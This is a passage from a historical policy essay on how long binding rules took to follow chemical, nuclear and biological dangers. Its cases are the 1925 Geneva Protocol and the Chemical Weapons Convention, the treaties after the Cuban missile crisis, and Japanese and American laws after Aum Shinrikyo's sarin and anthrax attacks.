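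These difficulties were all reasons to prefer a ban on use, which does not require anyone to tell a dye works from a weapons factory and treats countries with and without a chemical industry alike. Many delegates had no instructions to negotiate one and wanted to leave it to a later conference. On 5 June Burton suggested taking the text from the Washington treaty, which the great powers had already signed. He added that President Coolidge was prepared to call his own conference if they did not act. The delegates agreed to use the Washington text. On 8 June they accepted a Polish amendment adding "bacteriological methods of warfare", and on 17 June they opened the Geneva Protocol for signature.

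With a text ready, the last stage took 12 days. This fits the view that preparation matters, but governments used the text during a trade negotiation, not in response to a new disaster. Zanders argues that the Protocol might never have existed if the United States had ratified an earlier arms-trade convention in 1919, because governments would have had no reason to hold the 1925 conference.

The Polish amendment anticipated germ warfare, although the wider rule it belonged to followed a war. Saboteurs had tried to spread disease during the First World War, but no army had used germs on any notable scale. The scientists the League consulted in 1923 and 1924 saw germ weapons as a possible future danger but doubted their military value at the time. Poland had just lived through epidemics of typhus, cholera and influenza, and it feared what the Soviet Union might develop.

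### What the Protocol left out

The Geneva Protocol is one page long and bans only the use of gas and germs in war, so its parties could go on developing, making and storing both. It provided for no inspections and created no body to investigate suspected breaches.

The Geneva Protocol bound its parties only "as between themselves", so a party could still use gas against a state that had not joined, or against rebels in a colony. Many governments also ratified it with reservations that released them from the Protocol towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* points out that these reservations turned a ban on use into a promise not to use gas first. Governments could accept that promise without giving up their chemical arsenals, and it gave them a reason to keep those arsenals.

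Compliance was mixed. Italy had ratified the Protocol, yet its forces used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the League did nothing about it. Japan, which had not ratified, used chemical weapons in China. A lobby of chemical companies, leading chemists, veterans and officers of the army's Chemical Warfare Service kept the Protocol from passing the US Senate, and the United States joined only in 1975. In Europe, both sides in the Second World War made tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons but did not use them on the battlefield.

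### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and from 1983 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops. Iran says it treated 60,000 soldiers for their effects. In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people and injuring about 10,000. Because the victims lived in Iraq, it was doubtful whether an agreement between states protected them.

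Governments reacted weakly. The United States was hostile to Iran and muted in its criticism of Iraq, and Reagan administration officials suggested that Iran might have been responsible for Halabja. In January 1989 a conference in Paris sought to restore the Protocol's authority. Zanders writes that an understanding emerged after the conference that the ban also covered internal wars. This clarified the existing rule but added no duty to give up weapons.

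That duty came with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in Paris in January 1993 and which took effect in April 1997. It bans making and holding chemical weapons as well as using them, requires members to destroy their stocks, and has inspectors check that they comply. It uses the general purpose criterion to handle the dual-use problem that defeated the 1925 export proposal.

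There are two explanations for the timing of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Price describes it as the international community's response to Iraq's attacks. The Carnegie Council credits the end of the Cold War, which made it possible to complete a treaty built on American and Soviet negotiations in the 1980s.

The order of events favours the second explanation. Talks on a chemical treaty began in Geneva before Iraq's first attack, and the United States presented a full draft in 1984. Inspection was the hardest question, because the Soviet government had long refused to let foreigners inspect its military sites. It accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987, seven months before Halabja. By then Iraq had been using gas for about four years, and its attacks had done little to bring a treaty closer. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also changing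 its position on inspections for nuclear weapons at the time.

Iraq probably mattered more for what followed. Its attacks showed that a middling power could make gas and use it with little punishment, which gave Washington and Moscow a common interest in stopping the spread. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces expected Iraq to use gas against them. That May, President George H. W. Bush announced that once the convention was in force, the United States would give up its right to retaliate with chemical weapons and would destroy all of its own. Without Iraq, the superpowers would probably still have reached a treaty, perhaps later and with fewer members, but a treaty seems much less likely if the Cold War had continued.

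The Geneva Protocol may also have made disarmament easier in the long run. Zanders argues that governments found it increasingly hard to justify spending on weapons they had promised not to use first. Any such effect was slow, as the large arsenals of the Cold War show.

### Whether horror produced the ban

Some evidence supports the simple story that the wartime gas attacks led to the Protocol. The Protocol came after the attacks and covered the same hazard, and the people who made it referred to the war. Root told the Washington conference that the treaty condemned gas and chemicals "as they were used to the horror of all civilization". Without the war, governments would have had little reason in the 1920s to replace the Hague declaration.

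Price doubts that horror alone explains the treaties against gas, because the war was full of horrors that governments did not ban. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) notes that the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks most. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, declared in 1926 that gas was one of the most humane weapons of war. Price thinks gas was different because people objected to any use of it, even against soldiers, while they objected to other weapons mostly when armies turned them on civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked. Price attributes much of this difference to the 1899 ban, which had marked gas as illegitimate before armies could get used to it.

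The drafting history supports Price's argument. Root cited existing treaties to justify a new one, and the Protocol's preamble also states that earlier treaties had prohibited gas. The ban also influenced preparations for the next war. President Roosevelt opposed the use of gas, so American officers had trouble getting money for it and then felt too poorly equipped to start a chemical war. Price says the Germans also felt poorly equipped. Germany had defended its First World War gas attacks as comparatively humane, but by the 1980s Iraq was denying that it had used gas.

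But an early prohibition is not enough. The same 1899 conference also forbade armies to drop explosives from balloons, when hardly anyone could do so effectively. That declaration ran for only five years, several major powers declined to renew it in 1907, and bombing from the air became a normal part of war. Price himself attributes much of Hitler's restraint in using gas on the battlefield to fear of retaliation. An early ban may have made gas easier to stigmatise, but armies also had to refrain from using it long enough for the stigma to take hold.

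The 1925 Protocol was partly a response to gas in the trenches and partly an attempt to prevent gas attacks on cities. Writers on air power were predicting that bombers would drench cities in gas, which had not happened in the war. Some of the most frightening claims came from people promoting gas weapons. In 1921 the *New York Times* relied on reports from the Chemical Warfare Service for a headline about a poison that could kill with three drops. By 1926, when the Senate was considering the Protocol, members of the service were giving much milder assessments.

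### The lags

| Rule | Adopted or signed | In force | Time between Ypres and entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas projectiles | July 1899 | September 1900 | 14 years 8 months before |
| Versailles treaty (manufacture in Germany only) | June 1919 | January 1920 | 4 years 9 months after |
| Washington treaty | February 1922 | Never | – |
| Central American convention (five states) | February 1923 | November 1924 | 9 years 7 months after |
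| Geneva Protocol (use only) | June 1925 | February 1928 | 12 years 10 months after |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 82 years after |

The governance lag between Ypres and a binding ban on using gas in war was almost 13 years, if the Hague declaration is excluded because it did not cover gas released from cylinders. The United States was not bound by the ban until 60 years after Ypres. The convention banning possession entered into force 82 years after Ypres, 14 years after Iraq's first chemical attacks in 1983, and nine years after Halabja. Governments were still ratifying it when a sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

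The war accounts for some of the delay before the Protocol, since the enemies could hardly have negotiated a ban while they were fighting. But countries signed the Protocol six years and seven months after the armistice of November 1918, whereas the rules of 1986 and 1990 each came within a year and a half of the reactor accident or oil spill that prompted them. Gas had military value and powerful defenders, and France blocked the first agreement because it objected to the provisions on submarines.

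A crisis led to binding commitments much faster once the treaty existed. In August 2013 Syrian government forces killed more than 1,000 people with sarin in a suburb of Damascus. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention two months later, and international inspectors oversaw the destruction of the stocks it declared. Syria continued to use chlorine and nerve agents against its own population until 2018.

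## The Cuban missile crisis and the nuclear agreements that followed

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed very few people, unlike the gas attacks of the First World War, but three nuclear agreements followed it in less than five years. It is the leading example of a near miss that led to rules, although some version of each agreement had been written before the crisis began.

| Agreement | Earlier proposals | Signed | In force | Time from end of crisis to signature |
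|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Clauses in both sides' disarmament plans, 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | American and British draft, August 1962 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 months |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Costa Rica, 1958; Brazil, September 1962 | February 1967 | April 1969 | 4 years 3 months |

### The crisis and the hotline

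On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The missiles could reach anywhere from Canada to Lima, according to Brazilian diplomatic cables studied in *A crise dos mísseis soviéticos em Cuba (1962)* (Domínguez Avila, 2012). President Kennedy told the public about the missiles on 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

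Kennedy's advisers had about a week to deliberate in private, so the crisis does not quite meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. But the most dangerous days came after the crisis became public. The danger was also greater than US officials knew. Buchleiter notes in *Crises as Catalysts* that over a hundred tactical nuclear missiles had already reached Cuba undetected by US intelligence.

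Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated by letter, and a coded message could take half a day to get through. On 28 October Khrushchev had his answer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Before the crisis, both governments had included better communications in their plans for general disarmament, but those plans were making no progress. The crisis gave them a reason to agree on this item separately, and it was easy to accept because it limited no weapons.

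### Nine years of argument about testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. If Castle Bravo is taken as the first clear demonstration of the danger from fallout, the governance lag was nine years and seven months.

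Governments spent much of that time arguing about cheating. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes the first Soviet proposal, in May 1955, as propaganda, because it came with a demand to close all foreign military bases. President Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957 but wanted inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as a cover for spying. Serious talks began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

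Underground tests were the technical obstacle to a ban on all tests, because instruments of the time could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake and might miss a small one in a large cavern. Tests in the air, under water or in space were much easier to detect from a distance, so a ban on those alone would need no inspectors. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, but Khrushchev refused.

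That same month Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body that reported to the president. Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that its staff wrote a short text for a limited ban in the summer of 1962. They also drafted a full ban, which took up most of the government's attention because of its inspection rules, while the limited version went through almost without discussion. The American and British delegations presented both texts in Geneva on 27 August 1962, eight weeks before Kennedy's speech on Cuba. The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both.

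So before the crisis there was already a forum, a text and agreement between Washington and London. What was missing was Soviet consent.

### How the limited ban came about

After the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a full test ban before they settled on a limited one. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory as part of a full ban. He had the impression that an American negotiator had privately said three would be enough. Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept so few, since the United States had recently been asking for twenty. Talks in New York broke up at the end of January 1963, and Khrushchev felt that the Americans had rebuffed an offer he had made in good faith.

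Macmillan wrote to Kennedy on 16 March to revive the matter, and after a month of redrafting the two leaders proposed sending special envoys to Moscow. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote on 24 April that Khrushchev was clearly not going to move. Two weeks later Khrushchev accepted the envoys. On 10 June Kennedy publicly promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. On 2 July Khrushchev said for the first time that he could accept a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space even if underground testing continued. The envoys began work from the August 1962 draft on 15 July and finished ten days later.

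The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis ended.

### Whether the crisis made the difference

Goodby writes that most people regard the crisis as the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a test ban. The best evidence is Khrushchev's letter of December 1962. He had seemed to lose interest after the spy plane incident, but in the letter, sent seven weeks after the crisis, he offered a concession on inspections that his government had been refusing.

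However, the order of events alone is weak evidence that the crisis led to the treaty. By October 1962, negotiators had failed for four years. Laplace's rule of succession, used above for the oil spill bill, gives a (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in six, chance of a treaty in the fifth year. The treaty could therefore have come within a year of the crisis by coincidence, though this was unlikely.

Fallout explains the content of the 1963 test ban treaty better than the crisis does. The danger in October 1962 was nuclear war, which the treaty does not directly prevent. It bans the kinds of explosion that spread radioactive material, and its preamble mentions contamination of the environment. On a strict definition, the focusing event was the Castle Bravo test rather than the crisis, because the treaty covered the hazard of fallout. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial)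 Time and Space* (2022) gives much of the credit to newly independent states and peace activists. In 1959, for example, an international group set out from Ghana to obstruct France's first nuclear test in the Sahara. But protest had been strong for years, and both superpowers had resumed testing in spite of it, so fallout alone cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963.

Fear of proliferation is also a weak explanation for the timing of the test ban. Kennedy usually mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons when he argued for a ban, and Soviet leaders worried about a Chinese bomb. But both concerns already existed in August 1962, when the Soviet delegation rejected nearly the same text that the Soviet Union signed in 1963.

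The split between the Soviet Union and China fits the dates better, because it was approaching its peak in the summer of 1963. Once Khrushchev had given up on keeping Beijing's friendship, he had less to lose from a treaty with the West. But Thompson had predicted the opposite, that the split would leave Khrushchev too preoccupied with China to think seriously about testing. Since experts at the time could draw either conclusion from the split, it is easy to make it fit the outcome afterwards. Still, it may explain why Khrushchev changed his position in July and not in January.

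Satellites are the least convincing explanation for the treaty. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in October 1963, just after the treaty took effect. Experts already thought that existing sensors could monitor a ban on all but underground tests, and this had not changed since the Soviet refusal.

The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, though it is harder to say by how much, and gave both leaders a reason to persist after the failure in New York. Goodby thinks that without the arms control agency the important decisions would probably have been delayed until a second Kennedy term. He worked there and drafted some of the letters, so he may overrate its role, but the ten-day negotiation in Moscow would have been hard to manage without a text to work from.

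### Which came first in Latin America

The Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first inhabited region to ban nuclear weapons. Accounts of its origins differ. The Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* calls the crisis a catalyst for Brazil's proposal, while the State Department's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* dates the first Brazilian proposal to the middle of 1962, a few months before the crisis.

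On 20 September 1962, a month before Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Brazil's delegate, Afonso Arinos de Melo Franco, told the UN General Assembly that his country favoured nuclear-free zones in principle and that "Latin America might form such a zone". FUNAG's *Brazil in the United Nations 1946-2011* prints the speech, and the United Nations' official record (1962) contains the same passage. The suggestion was a single sentence in a long speech, with no draft attached.

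On 23 October, the day after Kennedy's announcement, Brazil's ambassador in Washington urged his government to turn the suggestion into a formal resolution. In *Telegram from Brazilian Embassy in Washington*, Campos (1962) argued that a UN decision would let Cuba and the Soviet Union save face. Brazil presented a draft on 29 October, the day after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The crisis therefore prompted a resolution based on an idea that already existed.

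Brazil gave conflicting accounts of whether the crisis prompted its proposal to denuclearize Latin America. A bulletin quoted in a Brazilian telegram of November 1962 reported that Brazil had told the UN its proposal was not motivated by the crisis. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Denuclearization of Latin America*, another Brazilian delegate said that the attempt to bring nuclear weapons into the region had led to the draft. Brazil was looking for votes in 1962, which may be why it played down the connection with Cuba.

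An older plan had failed for political reasons. According to *Common Security in Latin America* (Serrano, 1992), Costa Rica proposed in 1958 that Latin American states give up nuclear weapons, while the United States would keep the right to negotiate their deployment in the region. Mexico objected that the plan would strengthen the strong. Mexico was also unenthusiastic about Brazil's draft in October 1962 and criticised its hasty presentation.

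By January 1963 Mexico had changed its mind and taken over the initiative. Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* attributes Mexico's activity partly to the crisis, which had made the government aware of how exposed the country would be in a war between the superpowers. In April the presidents of Mexico, Brazil, Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador declared they were ready to sign a treaty. Negotiations ran from November 1964 to February 1967.

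The Treaty of Tlatelolco forbids its members to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons or to let anyone else station them on their territory. It therefore covers what the Soviet Union did in Cuba, and is a closer match than the test ban to the definition of a rule that follows a shock. It also took much longer than the test ban to bring in the countries that mattered most. Cuba demanded that the United States return its base at Guantánamo, stayed out of the negotiations, and became a full member only in 2002. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, held out until the mid-1990s. Brazil, which had first suggested a nuclear-weapon-free zone at the UN, started a secret military nuclear programme in the 1970s.

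### What the agreements left alone

The test ban moved most testing underground, where it continued for three decades. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had opposed the treaty, and Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese think the treaty slowed progress towards a full ban because it reduced public pressure by removing the most visible and unpopular part of the arms race.

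France and China did not join the treaty. France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, so the ban did not stop the spread of weapons as Kennedy had hoped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a less direct result of the crisis.

None of the three agreements limited the number of weapons the superpowers held, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 30,000 warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The test ban treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which was its main purpose.

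### Why this near miss had an effect

The people who could change the rules learn of most near misses secondhand, if at all. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev made the decisions themselves, and each knew that a mistake could destroy his country, so neither had to be persuaded afterwards that the danger had been real. A test ban also depended most on their agreement, so they could act on their alarm without waiting for years of hearings or a conference of a hundred states.

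Living through the crisis seems to have moved leaders who already had some interest in an arms control agreement and the power to make one. Kennedy had wanted a test ban since before the crisis, and Khrushchev had scientists urging one on him. Others who lived through it were not persuaded. Thompson, whose advice had helped Kennedy through the crisis, doubted in spring 1963 that a test ban was worth pursuing, and that July each of the Joint Chiefs still said that the limited ban was not in the national interest. Fidel Castro, who had been closer to the missiles than any of them, kept Cuba out of the Latin American treaty.

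It also had to take effect while those leaders were still in office. Kennedy was assassinated six weeks after the test ban entered into force, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964.

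## Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the laws they prompted

In 1990, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo drove around Tokyo trying to poison people. Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, who knew in October 1962 that they were in danger, Japanese officials did not learn of the attempts for years. By 1995 the group had attacked the public with biological weapons, which failed to kill anyone, and with the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than 20 people. Japan's lawmakers therefore faced two hazards from the same group at about the same time.

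*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account of the weapons programmes. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members in about 2008, and several of his team's interviewees were on death row. Visits lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. The Japanese police had mainly collected evidence for the sarin trials, so much of what is known about the biological attacks relies on memories that were 15 to 20 years old.

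### What the authorities knew

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. He later preached that the end of the world was near. The Tokyo government at first refused to register Aum as a religious corporation, but gave way in August 1989 after members harassed officials and threatened to sue. Registration brought tax advantages and some protection from official interference. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. There was an Aum badge in the family's flat, but the police did not solve the case until 1995.

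Asahara ordered the biological programme after Aum's candidates lost badly in the parliamentary election of February 1990. On 20 to 40 occasions between March and July, members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. In October the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. The group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

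The anthrax attack of 1993 did attract notice. On 30 June the environmental office in Kameido, a district of eastern Tokyo, logged 41 complaints about a foul smell from Aum's eight-storey headquarters. The next day neighbours saw mist coming from the roof and made another 118 complaints. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, report that officials asked to inspect the building and Aum refused. The officials took a sample of oily fluid from the outside wall and refrigerated it. On 2 July Asahara agreed to stop and move out, and when the officials got in two weeks later they found no equipment.

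The fluid contained anthrax bacteria, but no laboratory tested it for microbes until 1999. The tests showed that Aum had sprayed a vaccine strain that is generally harmless to healthy people. In a survey that year, doctors at 39 local clinics and hospitals remembered no anthrax cases.

On 27 June 1994 Aum members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to kill judges who were about to rule in a civil case against the group. The judges survived. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by PSIA, the Japanese agency that monitors the group, counts 140 injured and eight dead, one of whom died years later. The police identified sarin within a week but wrongly suspected a local man after finding weedkiller at his home. He had called for help, and his wife was among the worst injured. Lawyers opposed to Aum say they had already told the police in April about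 sermons in which Asahara talked about sarin.

Senior police officers began to suspect Aum within weeks, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency. By early August the police knew that the injured included a judge in Aum's case and that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On 16 November the agency's laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near an Aum site in Yamanashi Prefecture.

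The police did not raid the site for another four months. Danzig and colleagues stress that no Japanese statute forbade making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute Aum for that alone. Kakimi gives other reasons. Officials feared for their officers' safety at a sarin plant and needed protective clothing from the military. They also wanted to use Tokyo's best detectives, who had no jurisdiction because no known Aum crime had taken place in the capital. The detectives gained jurisdiction on 28 February 1995, when Aum members abducted the manager of a Tokyo notary's office, who died in captivity. The police set a raid for 22 March. Its legal basis was the abduction, not sarin, as Nishihara notes in *Der Fall der AUM-Sekte und sein Hintergrund*.

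The missing law probably explains only part of the delay, because seven people had already died at Matsumoto and killing them was murder regardless of the weapon.

In 1995 a newspaper report disrupted the weapons programme before the police did. On 1 January the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the sarin residue on its front page, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Aum's leaders, again expecting a raid, ordered members to destroy the group's stocks, which took until the end of February. When the leaders learned in March that a raid was coming, members had to make sarin in a hurry, and it was much weaker than the sarin used at Matsumoto.

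On the morning of 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five trains on three subway lines through Kasumigaseki, the government district. Five days earlier they had tried to release botulinum toxin at Kasumigaseki station, but that had also failed. PSIA counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, while the review of Kakimi's book gives 14 dead. The injury figure is the number of people who received compensation. Danzig and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

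### Japan's laws

The government promulgated the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) on 21 April 1995, 32 days after the subway attack. The law bans making, importing, possessing or transferring sarin, and lets the cabinet add other substances that are as dangerous. *Day 41*, an entry in a daily chronicle of the affair, reports that the law took effect on 1 May and also covered trade in the raw materials. The entry criticizes the law for not taking into account that these were common industrial chemicals.

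Lawmakers were working during a crisis. On 30 March a gunman had seriously wounded the head of the National Police Agency, in an attack that Baffelli and Reader say many people attribute to Aum. On 5 May Aum members tried to release cyanide gas in the subway. The police arrested Asahara on 16 May.

The sarin law was clearly a response to the attack, but another law originated in a treaty. On 5 April, 16 days after the attack, the government promulgated an act to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Japan had signed in January 1993. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) takes its definitions from the convention. Officials could hardly have written such a technical act in 16 days, so they must have prepared most of it earlier, though the attack may have sped up its passage. Japan ratified the convention on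 15 September 1995, and would very probably have done so without Aum.

The convention requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to produce chemical weapons. If Japan had passed its act implementing the convention a year earlier, the police would have had an offence to charge when they found the sarin residue in November 1994. They would still have worried about jurisdiction and protective clothing, but they would not have needed an abduction to justify a search.

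The other Japanese laws dealt with organisations instead of weapons. In October 1995 a Tokyo court used existing law to strip Aum of its status as a religious corporation. In December parliament amended that law. The amendment put corporations active in more than one prefecture under the education ministry, and it required all but the smallest religious corporations to file yearly lists of their officers and assets. Aum was the obvious reason for the change, but the governing Liberal Democrats also had a political motive, because Soka Gakkai, a far larger Buddhist movement, supported the main opposition party.

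Aum continued to meet after it lost its legal status. In July 1996 the government asked an independent commission to ban the group under a 1952 anti-subversion law, which no government had ever used to dissolve an organisation. The commission refused in January 1997 because it saw too little evidence that Aum would commit such violence again in the near future. Legal safeguards therefore limited the government's response even after a chemical attack on the capital. Parliament passed a milder law in December 1999, after residents in several towns protested against the group's return. It allows the authorities to inspect the premises of organisations whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder, and to demand lists of their members and property. Aum's successor groups have been subject to it since 2000.

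### American laws and the bomb in Oklahoma City

The effect of the Tokyo attack on American law is harder to isolate because a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City 30 days later, on 19 April 1995, and killed 168 people. Any later American counter-terrorism measure followed both attacks. A measure's content gives some idea of which attack influenced it more, since the Oklahoma City bomb contained no chemical or biological weapon.

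President Clinton signed a counter-terrorism directive on 21 June 1995. It made preventing terrorists from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons a top priority, and divided the work of responding to an attack among federal agencies. The Tokyo attack probably accounts for much of the emphasis on these weapons. But the directive gave instructions to the government and created no legal duties for people who hold dangerous materials.

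The same is true of the preparedness law of September 1996, usually named after Senators Nunn, Lugar and Domenici. It paid for training police, firefighters and medical workers to cope with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, initially in 120 cities. The law is directly linked to Aum, since Nunn's staff had investigated the group and presented their findings at hearings in October 1995. Their chronology, which FAS reproduces, lists the group's 1992 trip to Zaire to look for the Ebola virus. But the law was mainly a spending programme, so it does not count here as a binding rule.

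The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996 created binding rules. The Oklahoma City bombing gave it most of its momentum, but the Clinton administration had already sent Congress a counter-terrorism bill in February 1995, before both the bombing and the Tokyo subway attack. Most of the act dealt with other matters, such as restricting appeals by prisoners, including those on death row, and banning fundraising for foreign terrorist groups. One section required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and regulate their transfer. This was the origin of the "select agent" rules, named after the agents on the list.

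A case in Ohio probably did more than either attack to produce that section. In May 1995, less than two months after the Tokyo attack, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying in his order. Japanese police had faced much the same gap in the law with sarin. Harris hurt nobody, but his purchase exposed the gap when the Tokyo attack had already made officials nervous.

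*Pathogen Security* lists Kameido, the subway attack, Oklahoma City and the attacks of 2001 among the events that influenced American controls, but the list does not show how much each contributed. Most plausibly, in 1995 the subway attack created the worry, Harris exposed the gap in the rules, and the Oklahoma City bombing provided a bill that was certain to pass.

The new rules took effect in April 1997. Laboratories that sent or received a listed organism had to register with the government and document each transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any could keep it without registering, although Congress had stated in the 1996 act that possession should be regulated too. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001.

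The Tokyo subway attack had little visible effect on when the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. In September 1996, 18 months after the attack, its supporters still lacked enough votes to approve it and called off the vote. The Senate finally approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it was due to enter into force with or without the United States. The timing fits that deadline much better than it fits the attack. Supporters did cite Aum in arguing for the treaty, but the argument was imperfect because, as Arai, a Japanese disarmament specialist, points out, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons were not primarily meant to prevent terrorism. The part that applied to groups like Aum was the requirement that member countries pass criminal laws, which Congress did not do until October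 1998.

### Sarin law in weeks, pathogen law after a decade

Japan took far longer to control the organisms that Aum had tried to use. The dates for sarin and anthrax make the difference plain:

| | Sarin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| First release that neighbours noticed | June 1994 | June 1993 |
| Laboratory identified the agent | July 1994 | 1999–2001 |
| Public learned what Aum had done | March 1995 | May 1996 |
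| Binding controls on possession took effect | May 1995 | June 2007 |
| Time from release to controls | 10 months | 14 years |

In its counter-terrorism plan of December 2004, the Japanese government acknowledged that the safekeeping of dangerous pathogens was still up to individual researchers and laboratory managers, and that not every facility necessarily had proper controls. It noted that the United States and Britain already required facilities to register, and told the health ministry to consider a law. Parliament amended the infectious diseases law in 2006. According to the health ministry, the amendment was promulgated on 8 December and the pathogen rules took effect on 1 June 2007.

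According to Yokohama city's *感染症法改正について（その2）*, a bulletin for local health workers, the amendment divided 49 pathogens and toxins into four classes. It banned possession of the first class, which includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Holders of agents in the second class, which includes anthrax and botulinum, need a permit, those with agents in the third must notify the government, and those with agents in the fourth must meet safety standards. The four classes are still in force in 2026.

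Secrecy explains less than three years of the 14-year delay. Prosecutors made the Kameido release public in May 1996, at Asahara's trial, and newspapers had reported signs of a biological programme only eight days after the subway attack (Los Angeles Times, *Japanese Sect Linked to Germ Weapons Plan*). For 11 years after prosecutors disclosed the attack, it was public knowledge that a group had sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, yet Japan still had no controls on who could keep it.

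An attack that had no victims and comes to light only years later lacks most of what makes an event focal. The release came out at Asahara's trial, but prosecutors did not charge the members responsible for the failed biological attempts, according to *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism* (Sugishima, 2012). *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) adds that the authorities were more interested in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties.

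When Japan did act, officials cited an attack in the United States. An earlier Yokohama bulletin attributes the 2006 amendment to the anthrax letters that killed five people there in 2001, and adds that bioterrorism had seemed unlikely until then. Aum had sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993.

The comparison is imperfect because the two rules differed in more than the visibility of the attacks behind them. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for sarin, so banning it placed little burden on anyone. Hospitals, universities and vaccine makers need pathogens, and a permit system meant inspections and paperwork for all of them. Lawmakers also had a more obvious gap to fill on chemical weapons. Japan had outlawed the production of biological weapons in 1982, when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but had no equivalent law for chemical weapons until April 1995.

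These differences could explain a delay of a few years after the subway attack, but probably not one of 12 years. New rules would inconvenience laboratories in the United States too. Aum had carried out its attacks in Japan, yet the US rules on transfers took effect a decade before Japan's rules on possession.

### Deaths as a guide to danger

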